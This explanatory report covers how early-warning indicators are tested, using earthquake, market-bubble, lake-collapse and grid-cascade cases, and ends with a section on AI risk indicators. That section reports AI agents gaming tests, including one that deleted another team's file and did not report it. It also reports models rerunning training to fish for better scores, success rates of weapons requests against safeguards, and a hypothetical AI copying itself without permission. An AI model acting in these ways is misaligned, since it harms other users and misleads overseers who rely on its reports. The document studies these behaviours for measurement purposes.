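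Bletery and Nocquet (2024), in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, used the 31 earthquakes with enough distant stations and confirmed that the signal vanishes after this correction. But they argue that the correction can also remove a real signal. When they added an artificial slip signal to real noise, the correction removed it too. This result depended on the noise they used, and in general the correction made the artificial signal easier to see.

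They also tested more directly for shared noise by keeping the recorded movements and shuffling the expected movements among the stations for each earthquake. If the whole network were drifting together, the shuffling should make little difference. The median shuffled ratio was 1.23, and they accept that shared noise may have produced a significant part of the signal. In 6.5 percent of the shuffles, the ratio was at least as high as with the correct arrangement.

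That is much less impressive than 0.03 percent, which may itself be too low because it depends on measures that suit the shape of this curve. Bletery and Nocquet call their smoothing window of 1 hour 50 minutes arbitrary. They say that the length of the continuous rise changes drastically when the window changes, but the ratio hardly does.

Their best counterargument is that the signal is strongest at the correct locations and for slip in roughly the correct direction, and there is no obvious reason why noise would match either. A later case shows that this argument is not conclusive. In *Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck Turkey and Syria in February 2023. They found a ratio of 3.67, higher than for any of 192 made-up earthquake times. The signal was strongest at the true starting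 point and survived the correction for shared noise.

The signal was nevertheless false. The earthquake struck at 1:17 a.m. Universal Time, and the software had processed each day's data separately, which left jumps in the station positions at midnight. When Wang and colleagues processed the two days continuously, the signal disappeared. This shows that a processing error can pass the tests for chance, location and shared noise. It does not refute the overall result for the 90 earthquakes, because few of them can have happened so soon after midnight.

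Look-ahead is another possible explanation. The software that calculates GPS positions works through the data forwards and then backwards, so movement during an earthquake could affect the positions calculated for the time before it. Bletery and Nocquet expect this effect to be negligible. When they replaced the expected movements with the jumps that the stations recorded during the earthquakes, the signal disappeared, whereas simple leakage should have made it stronger. They acknowledge that the movement could still affect earlier positions in a subtler way, through the estimates of satellite orbits and clocks.

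The researchers have withdrawn one part of their original claim, that a regular oscillation preceded the 2011 earthquake off Tohoku in Japan, and now attribute the oscillation to noise. The main claim remains unresolved. When they added recent earthquakes, bringing the total to 109, the ratio rose from 1.82 to 2.1, although the curve turned down in the final minutes. But that total includes the 90 earthquakes in which they first found the signal. A cleaner test would use the same window on only the 19 new earthquakes, but the signal is so faint that 19 are probably too few to settle the question.

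## How can an indicator be tested on events that have not happened yet?

The best protection against hindsight and data snooping is a prospective test, which means fixing every detail of a warning claim and then waiting. A faster alternative, which earthquake researchers call pseudo-prospective testing, is to forecast past events using only data from before each one. But *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* points out that researchers who know what happened may unintentionally build that knowledge into their models.

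### Running a prospective test

A grid operator could test the peak-load indicator in eight steps:

1. Freeze the code that calculates the load, name the data source, and decide what to do about missing readings.
2. Fix the threshold (90 percent), the horizon (seven days) and the rule for merging alarms.
3. Define the event and name an outside source that will decide whether it happened, such as the regulator's outage log.
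4. Choose a benchmark. This could be an alarm based on temperature alone, with its threshold set so that it is on for about the same share of time.
5. Choose the scoring rule, the end date and the result that would count as failure. Without a fixed end date, the operator could stop the test at a moment when the indicator happened to be ahead.
6. Deposit all of this with a third party that records the date.
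7. Run the code unchanged. If somebody finds a bug, the corrected version begins a new test and the old one continues.
8. Publish every alarm and every missed blackout.

If publishing an alarm might cause a panic, the operator can publish a cryptographic hash of it first. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and changing even one comma in the file gives a completely different string. The operator publishes the string on the day of the alarm and the file later, so that anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the file has not changed. However, a dishonest forecaster could publish hashes of a hundred forecasts and reveal only the correct one, so the third party also has to record how many hashes the forecaster publishes.

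### The Parkfield earthquake

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near Parkfield, a small town on California's San Andreas fault, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, used these dates to forecast the next one. They assumed that the 1934 earthquake had come a decade early, left it out, and fitted a line through the other five dates. This gave January 1988, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.2 years either way, so they expected the earthquake before 1993.

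Researchers also hoped to find short-term warning signs. In 1934 and 1966, a magnitude 5.1 foreshock had come 17 minutes before the main earthquake, and in 1966 an irrigation pipeline across the fault had broken about nine hours before. They therefore monitored the fault with seismometers, lasers and instruments that measure strain in the rock.

The Parkfield earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than eleven years late. *Comparison with the forecast*, from the California Integrated Seismic Network (CISN), reports that it broke the expected section of the fault and had the expected magnitude, but ruptured in the opposite direction from the previous three earthquakes and had no foreshock. The foreshock had looked like a promising indicator in hindsight, but it failed its first prospective test. In *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, Bakun,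 Aagaard and colleagues (2005) concluded from the lack of obvious precursors that reliable short-term prediction was still not possible.

The failure of the date forecast is harder to measure because Bakun and Lindh gave two versions. Under their 95 percent interval, an earthquake after early 1993 had only a 2.5 percent chance. But they warned in a note that this interval rested on very few earthquakes, and gave a 67 percent chance of an earthquake by spring 1993. If earthquakes struck at random at the same average rate, the chance of one by then would have been 31 percent. The miss therefore favours the random model by about 2 to 1 if we use the note (69 percent against 33), and by about 28 to 1 if we use the interval.

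The successful parts of the prediction are also open to dispute. *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* argues that the prediction was too vague in several respects, and that an earthquake matching its general description was reasonably likely to occur by chance. CISN adds that the 2004 earthquake was not late according to current models, which allow for less regular intervals between earthquakes. These models may describe the fault better, but they use a measure of irregularity calculated with the 2004 earthquake included, so they don't show that the original forecast was right.

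### A competition between earthquake forecasts

The Parkfield experiment tested one forecast in one place. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) describes a competition that a group of Californian researchers began planning in 2001. They divided the region, the period and the range of magnitudes into bins. Each team submitted the number of earthquakes it expected in each bin from 2006 to 2011, using only data from before 2006. The teams could not fit their models to earthquakes that had not happened yet, so overfitting could not improve their scores.

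Standard forms make the forecasts easy to compare. Suppose forecast A expects three earthquakes in the north and one in the south, while forecast B expects two in each. Three then strike in the north and one in the south. By the usual formula for random counts, this outcome is (3/2)³ × (1/2), or about 1.7, times as likely under A as under B. A's forecast was exactly right, but four earthquakes are only weak evidence that it is the better forecast.

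The competition grew into the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP). Its prospective tests use only data gathered after a team submits its model, according to *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024). *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) reports that an Italian experiment began on 1 August 2009 with eighteen forecasts covering five or ten years. By 2018, CSEP was testing more than 400 models and versions at four centres, according to *Preface to the Focus Section on the Collaboratory* (2018).

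CSEP also checks whether a forecast is consistent with what happened, regardless of how it compares with rival forecasts. In *EarthquakeNPP*'s (2024) version, a model simulates the next 24 hours 10,000 times at the start of each day, and researchers check whether the real earthquakes fall within the range of the simulations. They could not run this check on three of the study's five neural-network models, partly because those models generate simulations too slowly.

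The competition has changed some opinions. An analysis of the 2010–2012 earthquakes around Canterbury, New Zealand, found that models based on the physics of stress were more promising than researchers had thought, especially when combined with statistical models. But CSEP has learned much less about the largest earthquakes. *地震实验场的协同分布实验*, a study of earthquake test sites, quotes CSEP's ten-year review as calling the lack of large earthquakes in individual regions a major limitation. It also notes a problem that applies to Parkfield. Researchers used longer-term forecasts to choose sites for testing short-term ones, so when the longer-term forecasts were wrong, the short-term test could not take place as planned.

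### The sealed bubble forecasts

Didier Sornette's group at ETH Zurich tried something similar with financial markets. In their theory, buyers imitate one another during a bubble, so the price grows faster than exponentially and oscillates more and more quickly as the end approaches. The researchers scanned thousands of price series for this pattern using a formula with seven parameters, one of which is the bubble's most likely end date.

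In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) sealed three forecasts on 2 November 2009 and a fourth on 23 December. They published hashes of the forecasts at once but withheld the forecasts themselves for six months, partly to avoid influencing speculators. They promised to reveal every forecast, right or wrong. For each forecast, they assigned a 60 percent chance to the bubble ending within an inner window and a 90 percent chance to it ending within a wider outer window.

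| Asset | Inner window | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian share index | 27 Oct to 29 Nov 2009 | Growth stopped around the window, but an 11% fall came about two weeks after the outer window closed |
| European corporate bond index | 27 Oct 2009 to 16 Jan 2010 | Growth had slowed one to two months before the forecast, and the largest later fall was 0.7% |
| Gold | 5 Nov 2009 to 25 Feb 2010 | A 13% fall began in the window |
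| Cotton | 31 Dec 2009 to 16 Mar 2010 | A 12% fall began in the window, but the price rebounded |

The group counted the Brazilian index and gold as successes and cotton as a partial one. But they had not defined success beforehand, and acknowledged that they ideally should have. If success had meant a fall of at least 10 percent that began inside the outer window, gold and cotton would have passed and the Brazilian index would have failed. The group also had not calculated how often a random window would succeed, and cotton had fallen by similar amounts several times in the previous year.

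A later round shows how the number of forecasts can overstate the evidence. Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, forecast end dates for 25 assets and afterwards gave at least 15 of them the top score, on a scale they called "somewhat subjective". At least 13 of those 15 had a major correction within three days of 10 November 2010, the last day of data in the forecasts. When many markets fall together, the result is closer to one success than to 13. The hashes proved that nobody had changed the forecasts, but without a scoring rule, judging their success was still partly subjective.

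### How many events does a test need?

Suppose an indicator's alarms cover 5 percent of the time. If the alarms were unrelated to the events, the chance of catching two events out of two would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. Two events can therefore be enough to show that an indicator beats chance. Catching two events out of three would happen by chance only 0.7 percent of the time.

An indicator can beat chance and still miss most disasters. To show that its hit rate is above 50 percent, we need a result that would be unlikely if the rate were exactly 50 percent. At that rate, four hits in four would happen 6.3 percent of the time, slightly above the usual 5 percent cutoff, and five in five would happen 3.1 percent of the time. With one miss, the indicator would need seven hits in eight to meet the cutoff.

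For an event that comes once a decade on average, the waits are long:

| Claim | Result needed | Average wait | Wait that is long enough 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than random alarms | 2 hits in 2 | 20 years | 47 years |
| Hit rate above 50% | 5 hits in 5 | 50 years | 92 years |
| Hit rate above 50%, with one miss | 7 hits in 8 | 80 years | 131 years |

The last column allows for the chance that the events are slow to arrive. A good indicator can also fail the test. If its true hit rate is 80 percent, it has only a 33 percent chance of catching all of the first five events.

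Showing that an indicator beats a good benchmark takes even longer, because most events do not distinguish between them. Suppose the benchmark catches 60 percent of events, and the indicator catches those and another 20 percent, with the same amount of time under alarm. Only the additional 20 percent are evidence that the indicator is better. If we require five such events and none that favour the benchmark, we need 25 events on average, which would take 250 years. We would need even more if the benchmark sometimes caught an event that the indicator missed.

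False alarms are much quicker to count, because they accumulate during quiet periods. After a year or two, we would know roughly how often a rule for halting trading would interrupt the market, even if no crash had happened. That could be enough to reject a rule that halts trading too often, but not to show that the indicator predicts crashes.

### Testing on smaller events

Few people can wait 50 years for a result, so researchers look for substitutes. One is a surrogate event, such as the Spanish trading halts. In the bubble experiment, Sornette and colleagues settled for moderate corrections as surrogates. They wrote that crashes like those of 1987 and 2000 come at most once or twice a decade, so a test on them would take too long compared with an academic career.

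The result applies to the rare event only if large failures develop in the same way as small ones, at least in what the indicator measures. Bakun and Lindh stated this assumption when they wrote that Parkfield's earthquakes were apparently large enough to have the essential features of a great earthquake.

Researchers can partly check the assumption by comparing the indicator's hit rate across surrogate events of different sizes. If the hit rate is 60 percent for the smallest blackouts and 20 percent for the largest, there is little reason to expect 60 percent for a national blackout. A steady hit rate across sizes is more encouraging, but the rare event may still differ from anything in the sample.

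### Causing a failure on purpose

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) deliberately pushed a lake in the northern United States into a different state. The lake was full of small fish and had only 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat them. The researchers added 42 more bass over two summers, and the bass then bred. As the small fish declined, the animals they fed on shifted toward larger species, which eat more algae. The researchers compared the lake with a nearby one that bass already dominated.

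A model of the lake had predicted signs of critical slowing down, the slower recovery expected in theory near a tipping point. The researchers looked for these signs in chlorophyll, a measure of algae. In 2009 and early 2010, chlorophyll at times varied much more in the altered lake than in the other one, and its recovery from small disturbances slowed almost to a stop. These signs appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing.

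This is much better evidence than a collapse found in the archives, because the researchers chose the lake and predicted the signs before anything happened. The comparison lake also makes weather an unlikely explanation. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* called the result a "validated" warning system, but with only one pair of lakes, the stronger signal would have appeared in the altered lake half the time by chance. With five pairs, the probability of getting that result in every pair by chance would be 3.1 percent. The food web was also already changing when the signs appeared, and the experiment did not test whether anyone could still have reversed it.

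To apply the result elsewhere, we have to assume that a natural collapse approaches as slowly as this one and that measurements are as frequent. Carpenter and colleagues say they designed the experiment to maximise the chance of detecting a warning. Sudden shocks or poor data could hide the same signs in another lake.

### Pooling similar systems

If a lake collapses once every fifty years, fifty such lakes should provide about one collapse a year. Pooling them works only if they collapse independently and through the same mechanism. Shallow lakes should be a favourable case, since *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes them as the ecosystems where theory gives the strongest reason to expect critical slowing down.

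O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested this on plankton records from nine lakes, using 44 data series that led up to a tipping point and 242 that did not. They prepared the data in whichever way gave the most correct predictions for the series that tipped, so their results are a best case.

Most indicators did no better than chance. The best group of methods, which combined several plankton series, had an estimated 59 percent chance of classifying monthly data correctly (95 percent range 38 to 77) and a 71 percent chance for yearly data (47 to 87). Both ranges include 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing. One version of a machine-learning model had a hit rate of 92 percent on monthly data but a false alarm rate of 80 percent. With rescaled data, these rates fell to 12 percent and 23 percent.

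Both assumptions behind pooling were also doubtful. Several of the lakes had changed abruptly without evidence of a tipping point, so there was no theoretical reason to expect a warning there. And O'Brien and colleagues identified only four tipping points, so many of the 44 series must describe the same events, which makes the real sample much smaller than 44.

An earlier study by Burthe and colleagues used 126 data sets on 55 groups of aquatic species. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) summarises its results as percentages of the tests:

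| Sign | True positives | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 9% | 53% | 38% |
| Rising autocorrelation | 13% | 47% | 40% |

These figures imply hit rates of roughly 20 and 24 percent, and precision of roughly 15 and 21 percent. They do not include correct negatives, so we cannot calculate the false alarm rate.

Reviews of published studies make indicators look much more reliable. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, reviewed 229 papers and found that 67.8 percent reported success and 3.4 percent reported failure. They warn that most of these studies looked back at known tipping points and that journals prefer positive results. The combined success rate therefore reflects the selection bias in the individual papers.

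*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, a 2026 honey bee study that included surviving colonies, also tested falling average hive temperature as a simple benchmark. The benchmark separated surviving colonies from collapsing ones slightly better than the signs of critical slowing down did, but the study describes even the benchmark as only modestly useful.

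### Simulation

A computer model can simulate thousands of collapses in an afternoon, along with as many quiet periods as needed. Test results from these simulations apply to the real world only if the model includes the mechanism that causes the rare failure, realistic disturbances, and the data an observer would have.

The honey bee researchers varied the last of these. In their model, a colony collapses when too many foraging bees die, and the theory does predict a warning. With 10,000 days of simulated data, every indicator they tried could reach statistical significance. But 10,000 days is more than 27 years, and the simulation ignores the seasons. They concluded that detecting the signs requires longer records and more frequent measurements than beekeepers usually have.

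The details of the model also affect the warning signs. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) shows that the signs can stay hidden until just before a tipping point if the observer measures the wrong aspect of the system. Inertia and the type of random disturbance can also strengthen or weaken them.

Simulation is more useful for rejecting an indicator than for confirming it. If an indicator fails in a model that matches the theory behind it, it will probably not do better with messier real data. Success in the model shows only that the indicator works when the theory is true.

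### Can anyone predict how large a cascade will be?

In some systems, large cascades may begin exactly like small ones. In a hypothetical grid where every line that fails has a 50 percent chance of taking down two more and a 50 percent chance of taking down none, half of all cascades end with the first line. About 8 percent take down more than 100 lines, and about 0.8 percent take down more than 10,000. The first failure is identical in every case, so we could not predict which cascade will become a disaster by measuring it. A system like this is critical, meaning each failure causes one more on average.

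Watching a cascade grow helps predict its final size, but it leaves less time to act. Once 100 lines have failed, the chance of losing more than 10,000 has risen from 0.8 to 10 percent.

Earthquakes may work in a similar way. Bakun and Lindh noted that the next Parkfield earthquake might stop at a break in the fault, as they thought was usual, or continue past it and reach magnitude 6.5 to 7. Small differences in stress or rock strength could determine which happened. They hoped there might be a warning of the larger earthquake, but saw no evidence that there had to be one.

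This argument limits what an indicator can predict, but an indicator can still be useful. If the grid is less heavily loaded, so that each failing line has a 40 percent chance of taking down two more, only about 0.2 percent of cascades exceed 100 lines, compared with 8 percent before. An indicator that measured the load could therefore detect a fortyfold increase in the chance that a cascade grows this large, although even a perfect indicator's warnings would usually be followed by a small cascade or none. Real systems are also less uniform than this model. If engineers know which lines connect two regions, the location of the first failure may help them predict how far it will spread.

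Under the model, engineers could also run a faster test by counting how often each failed line takes down others, instead of waiting for a large blackout. About 400 line failures would be enough to estimate the chance that a failed line takes down others to within five percentage points. But this assumes that the chance stays the same as the cascade grows. In a real grid, each failure adds load to the remaining lines, so an estimate based on small cascades could understate the chance of a large one.

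## Which AI risk indicators have been proposed, and what is each meant to precede?

Researchers cannot test most AI risk indicators on past disasters, because the disasters they worry about most have never happened. These include a pandemic engineered with an AI's help and the permanent loss of control over an AI system. Researchers therefore measure things they expect to change first, such as what AI systems can do, how often the systems cheat and how much they speed up AI research.

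Many of these measurements do not forecast anything by themselves. For example, a test can show that an AI model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, but not that anyone will try. Using the result as a warning requires the further claim that such models will lead to a certain kind of harm within a certain time. That claim can be wrong even if the test is accurate, so it needs its own evidence.

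### Dangerous-capability tests

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out what it will do if its models become dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI published early versions in late 2023, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) explains that the frameworks define high-risk levels of capability, and that reaching one triggers specific risk assessments and safeguards.

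The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a threshold as the point at which a model's potential risks warrant deeper inspection and sometimes stronger safeguards. A developer can apply such a threshold without predicting when harm will occur. But the brief calls choosing the threshold difficult because AI changes quickly and the understanding of its risks is at an early stage.

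Google DeepMind has one threshold for AI that automates AI research and another for AI that accelerates it. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, DeepMind's report on its Gemini 4 Argon model lists both as not reached. That result does not show how close the model came to either threshold.

Other tests measure whether safeguards work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports how often a single attempt to get help with a weapon gets past a model's safeguards:

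| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Even at these low rates, an attacker who keeps trying may succeed. If attempts were independent, at least one of 50 would get past Astra's biological safeguards about 77 percent of the time, and past Neon's about 96 percent. Real attempts are probably not independent, since a model that refuses one request is likely to refuse a similar one. The rates also do not measure whether the answers would help anyone build a working weapon.

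### Key risk indicators

Companies used early-warning indicators long before they worried about AI. Thomson Reuters defines key risk indicators (KRIs) as metrics that organisations use to identify and monitor threats before they materialise. For example, a bank might track how many experienced staff leave each month, since their replacements are likely to make more mistakes.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) adapts the idea to AI. A developer first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then sets a threshold for a KRI, such as a model's score on a set of tasks, and a matching threshold for a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work.

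Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model contributes to a mass poisoning. The developer estimates that if a model scores above 60 percent on a chemistry test and has no safeguards, the chance is 1 in 20. The safeguards then have to prevent at least 98 percent of those disasters. If a better model raises the chance to 1 in 5, they have to prevent at least 99.5 percent.

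The test measures knowledge of chemistry, so the developer has to estimate the figure of 1 in 20 from a model of how many people would attempt a poisoning, what else they would need and how often they would fail. If the true chance is 1 in 2, the developer could meet both thresholds and still run ten times the risk it meant to accept.

The European Commission published a code of practice with a similar structure in July 2025 to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the code agree to define tiers of risk in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that their model has not reached. They also estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far. This adds a time horizon, but for a new capability rather than a disaster.

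### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds on half of its attempts. A model with a four-hour time horizon has a 50 percent success rate on tasks that take people four hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, then fits a curve to the models' results. In a simple version of this curve, a model with time horizon H has these odds of completing a task that takes a person time t:

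log(odds of success) = b × log₂(H / t)

Here b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If H is four hours and b is 0.6, the model completes 86 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 23 percent of sixteen-hour tasks. Its success rate is 80 percent or higher only on tasks of about 48 minutes or less.

Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), from a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, lists how METR's estimates have grown:

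| Year | Model | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |

Equal steps on this scale may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder beyond that. Much of the tenfold increase from GPT-4 to o1 was in the 2-to-30-minute range, so the later increase from 40 minutes to six hours may represent more progress.

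The measure also becomes less precise as models approach the limit of the test. METR (2026) acknowledged that its January task set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not complete. It has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

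It is also unclear how far the time horizon applies to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared it with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' internal tasks are messier than METR's, so the benchmark and internal estimates could both be right, but the longer benchmark estimates may not apply to forecasts of when AI will take over a company's research.

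### How much of AI research can AI do?

The feared event here is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones. Progress could then become too fast for people to check whether each new system is safe.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe InnovationEval, a test they hope will give "early signs" that AI is close to automating AI research. They gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips and asked them to invent a training method. The models had no internet access and had never seen the recent human-written paper whose method Owen and Bye used for comparison.

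GPT-5.6 Sol's method appeared to achieve 35 percent of the human method's improvement, but it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 percent after Owen and Bye accounted for that. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which is data snooping. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

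Repeating this test is difficult because newer models may have learned the answer. GPT-6 Astra scored higher, but Owen and Bye think it mostly relied on memory of the paper. They would need an unseen paper for each new generation of models, and because some papers' methods will be easier to match than others, a rising score could reflect an easier paper.

Another proposed indicator is how much AI speeds up human researchers. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a training program run faster, with help from a randomly assigned model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The random assignment makes this a fair comparison of the two models, but the study was a pilot with only one task, which had a clear numerical goal.

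AI does worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* criticizes most tests of research ability for covering only narrow tasks whose results are easy to check.

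Epoch AI, the organisation behind InnovationEval, has tried to cover all of AI research by dividing it into more than sixty tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgments, but the list at least shows which parts of AI research the tests leave out.

METR has also studied a whole company, Anthropic. In November 2026 it estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

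A doubling of speed is compatible with the poor results on InnovationEval, because AI can help researchers a lot without being able to replace them. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's estimate to forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their forecast can turn out to be wrong, which makes it more testable than a measured speed-up. However, it only predicts what AI will be able to do, so even if it comes true, a second claim about the resulting harm will still need testing.

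### How often do AI agents cheat?

An AI agent cheats when it gets a good score without doing the task properly, for example by tampering with the program that marks its work. Gray Swan's tracker includes a test of this under "loss of control", one of its four categories of catastrophic risk. The test puts each agent in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which it cheated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives results from December 2026:

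| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a file of about 9 gigabytes that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

The differences between the best and worst models are too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences could be. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so if a regulator set an alarm at 5 percent, this test could not show whether the model was above or below it. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

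A cheating rate measures how a model behaves in a test. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) makes a prediction from such behavior in its headline, and quotes the view that these problems would arise "in settings where the stakes are higher". This is plausible, since an agent that ignores limits to finish a small task might also ignore them in a power station. But the prediction doesn't specify which failures will follow, or how much more likely they are at a cheating rate of 50 percent than at 5 percent.

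### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, and the OECD runs a monitor that looks for such incidents in the news. Both can reveal new kinds of failure. Using their counts to warn of large failures means treating small incidents as surrogate events, which assumes that large failures develop from the same causes.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers complaints about AI agents from public websites. An AI classifier sorted the 3,607 published reports by severity. It classified nearly four in five as involving no real damage or a recoverable loss, about one in six as costly to fix, and 121 (3.4 percent) as severe, meaning the harm was critical or irreversible.

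Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to write about an agent that deleted their files than about one that followed instructions. The total number of reports will also grow if more people use agents, even if each agent becomes safer. The project therefore also tracks the share of each month's reports that are severe. Greater use alone does not raise that share, but it would rise if people stopped reporting minor problems.

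### Questions that would change experts' minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts which questions about the near future, once answered, would most change their estimates of the long-term risk from AI. Each question needs a date and a rule for deciding the answer, both of which most measurements lack.

Suppose an expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 percent. She would raise this to 30 percent if an AI system copied itself to another company's computers without permission before 2030, and lower it to 5 percent if none did. For these numbers to be consistent, she must think the copying has a 20 percent chance of happening, because 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. Her estimate would rise by 20 points if it happened and fall by 5 if it didn't, an average change of 8 points when weighted by the chance of each outcome. A question whose answer would move her estimate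 by only one point either way is much less useful to her.

This method identifies what would persuade experts, but they may be persuaded by the wrong things. If many of them share a mistaken theory of how AI could cause a catastrophe, they will choose questions that fit that theory, and an answer that changes their minds will not be evidence that the risk has changed.

In a related forecast, FutureSearch estimates a chance of about 31 percent that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its AI-research thresholds by the end of 2027. This is the probability of the alarm, not of the harm the alarm is meant to precede.

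### What the warnings leave out

The grid operator's claim earlier had an event, a threshold, a horizon and an intended response. Most AI risk indicators have only some of these:

| Indicator | Event it is meant to precede | Threshold | Horizon | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability levels in safety frameworks | Severe harm that the capability makes possible | Set by each developer | Not needed to describe current ability | Closer inspection, sometimes stronger safeguards |
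| METR's time horizon | None on the graph, though forecasters use it to predict automated research | None on the graph | None on the graph | None on the graph |
| InnovationEval | Automation of AI research | Matching the human method is the natural pass mark | None given | None given |
| Gray Swan's cheating rates | Loss of control | None with the published scores | None with the published scores | None with the published scores |
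| Reward Hacking in the Wild's counts | None specified | None specified | None specified | None specified |
| FutureSearch's forecast | A report that a model has crossed a threshold | The report itself | End of 2027 | Not part of the forecast |

Only the safety frameworks connect a reading to an action, and only FutureSearch's forecast has a date by which it could turn out wrong. An indicator can be useful without these features, as METR's graph is to someone who wants to know how quickly AI is improving. Their absence becomes a problem when someone cites the graph as a warning without saying what would count as a false alarm.

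### Is it reasonable to act on an untested indicator?

The case for acting early is that proof may come only after the disaster. Even showing that an indicator beats chance usually takes at least two events, which is unacceptable if the event is a pandemic that kills millions. The Frontier Model Forum similarly describes preparing for risks that have not yet emerged as a challenge that sets AI frameworks apart from traditional risk management.

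Weak evidence can also be enough if the precaution is cheap. Under the cost-loss rule, safeguards that cost $5 million and would prevent a $10 billion disaster are worth adding if the chance of that disaster is above 1 in 2,000. A developer does not need a precise estimate to think that the risk from a dangerous model might be higher than this. A $2 billion pause to prevent the same disaster would be justified only if the chance were above 20 percent, which an untested indicator could rarely show.

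Another advantage of capability tests over VPIN is that they can measure an ability that a particular kind of harm requires. A model cannot give someone expert help with a weapon if it lacks the knowledge, whereas a market can crash without a high VPIN. We can therefore learn something about the danger from a good test of such an ability before anyone is hurt.

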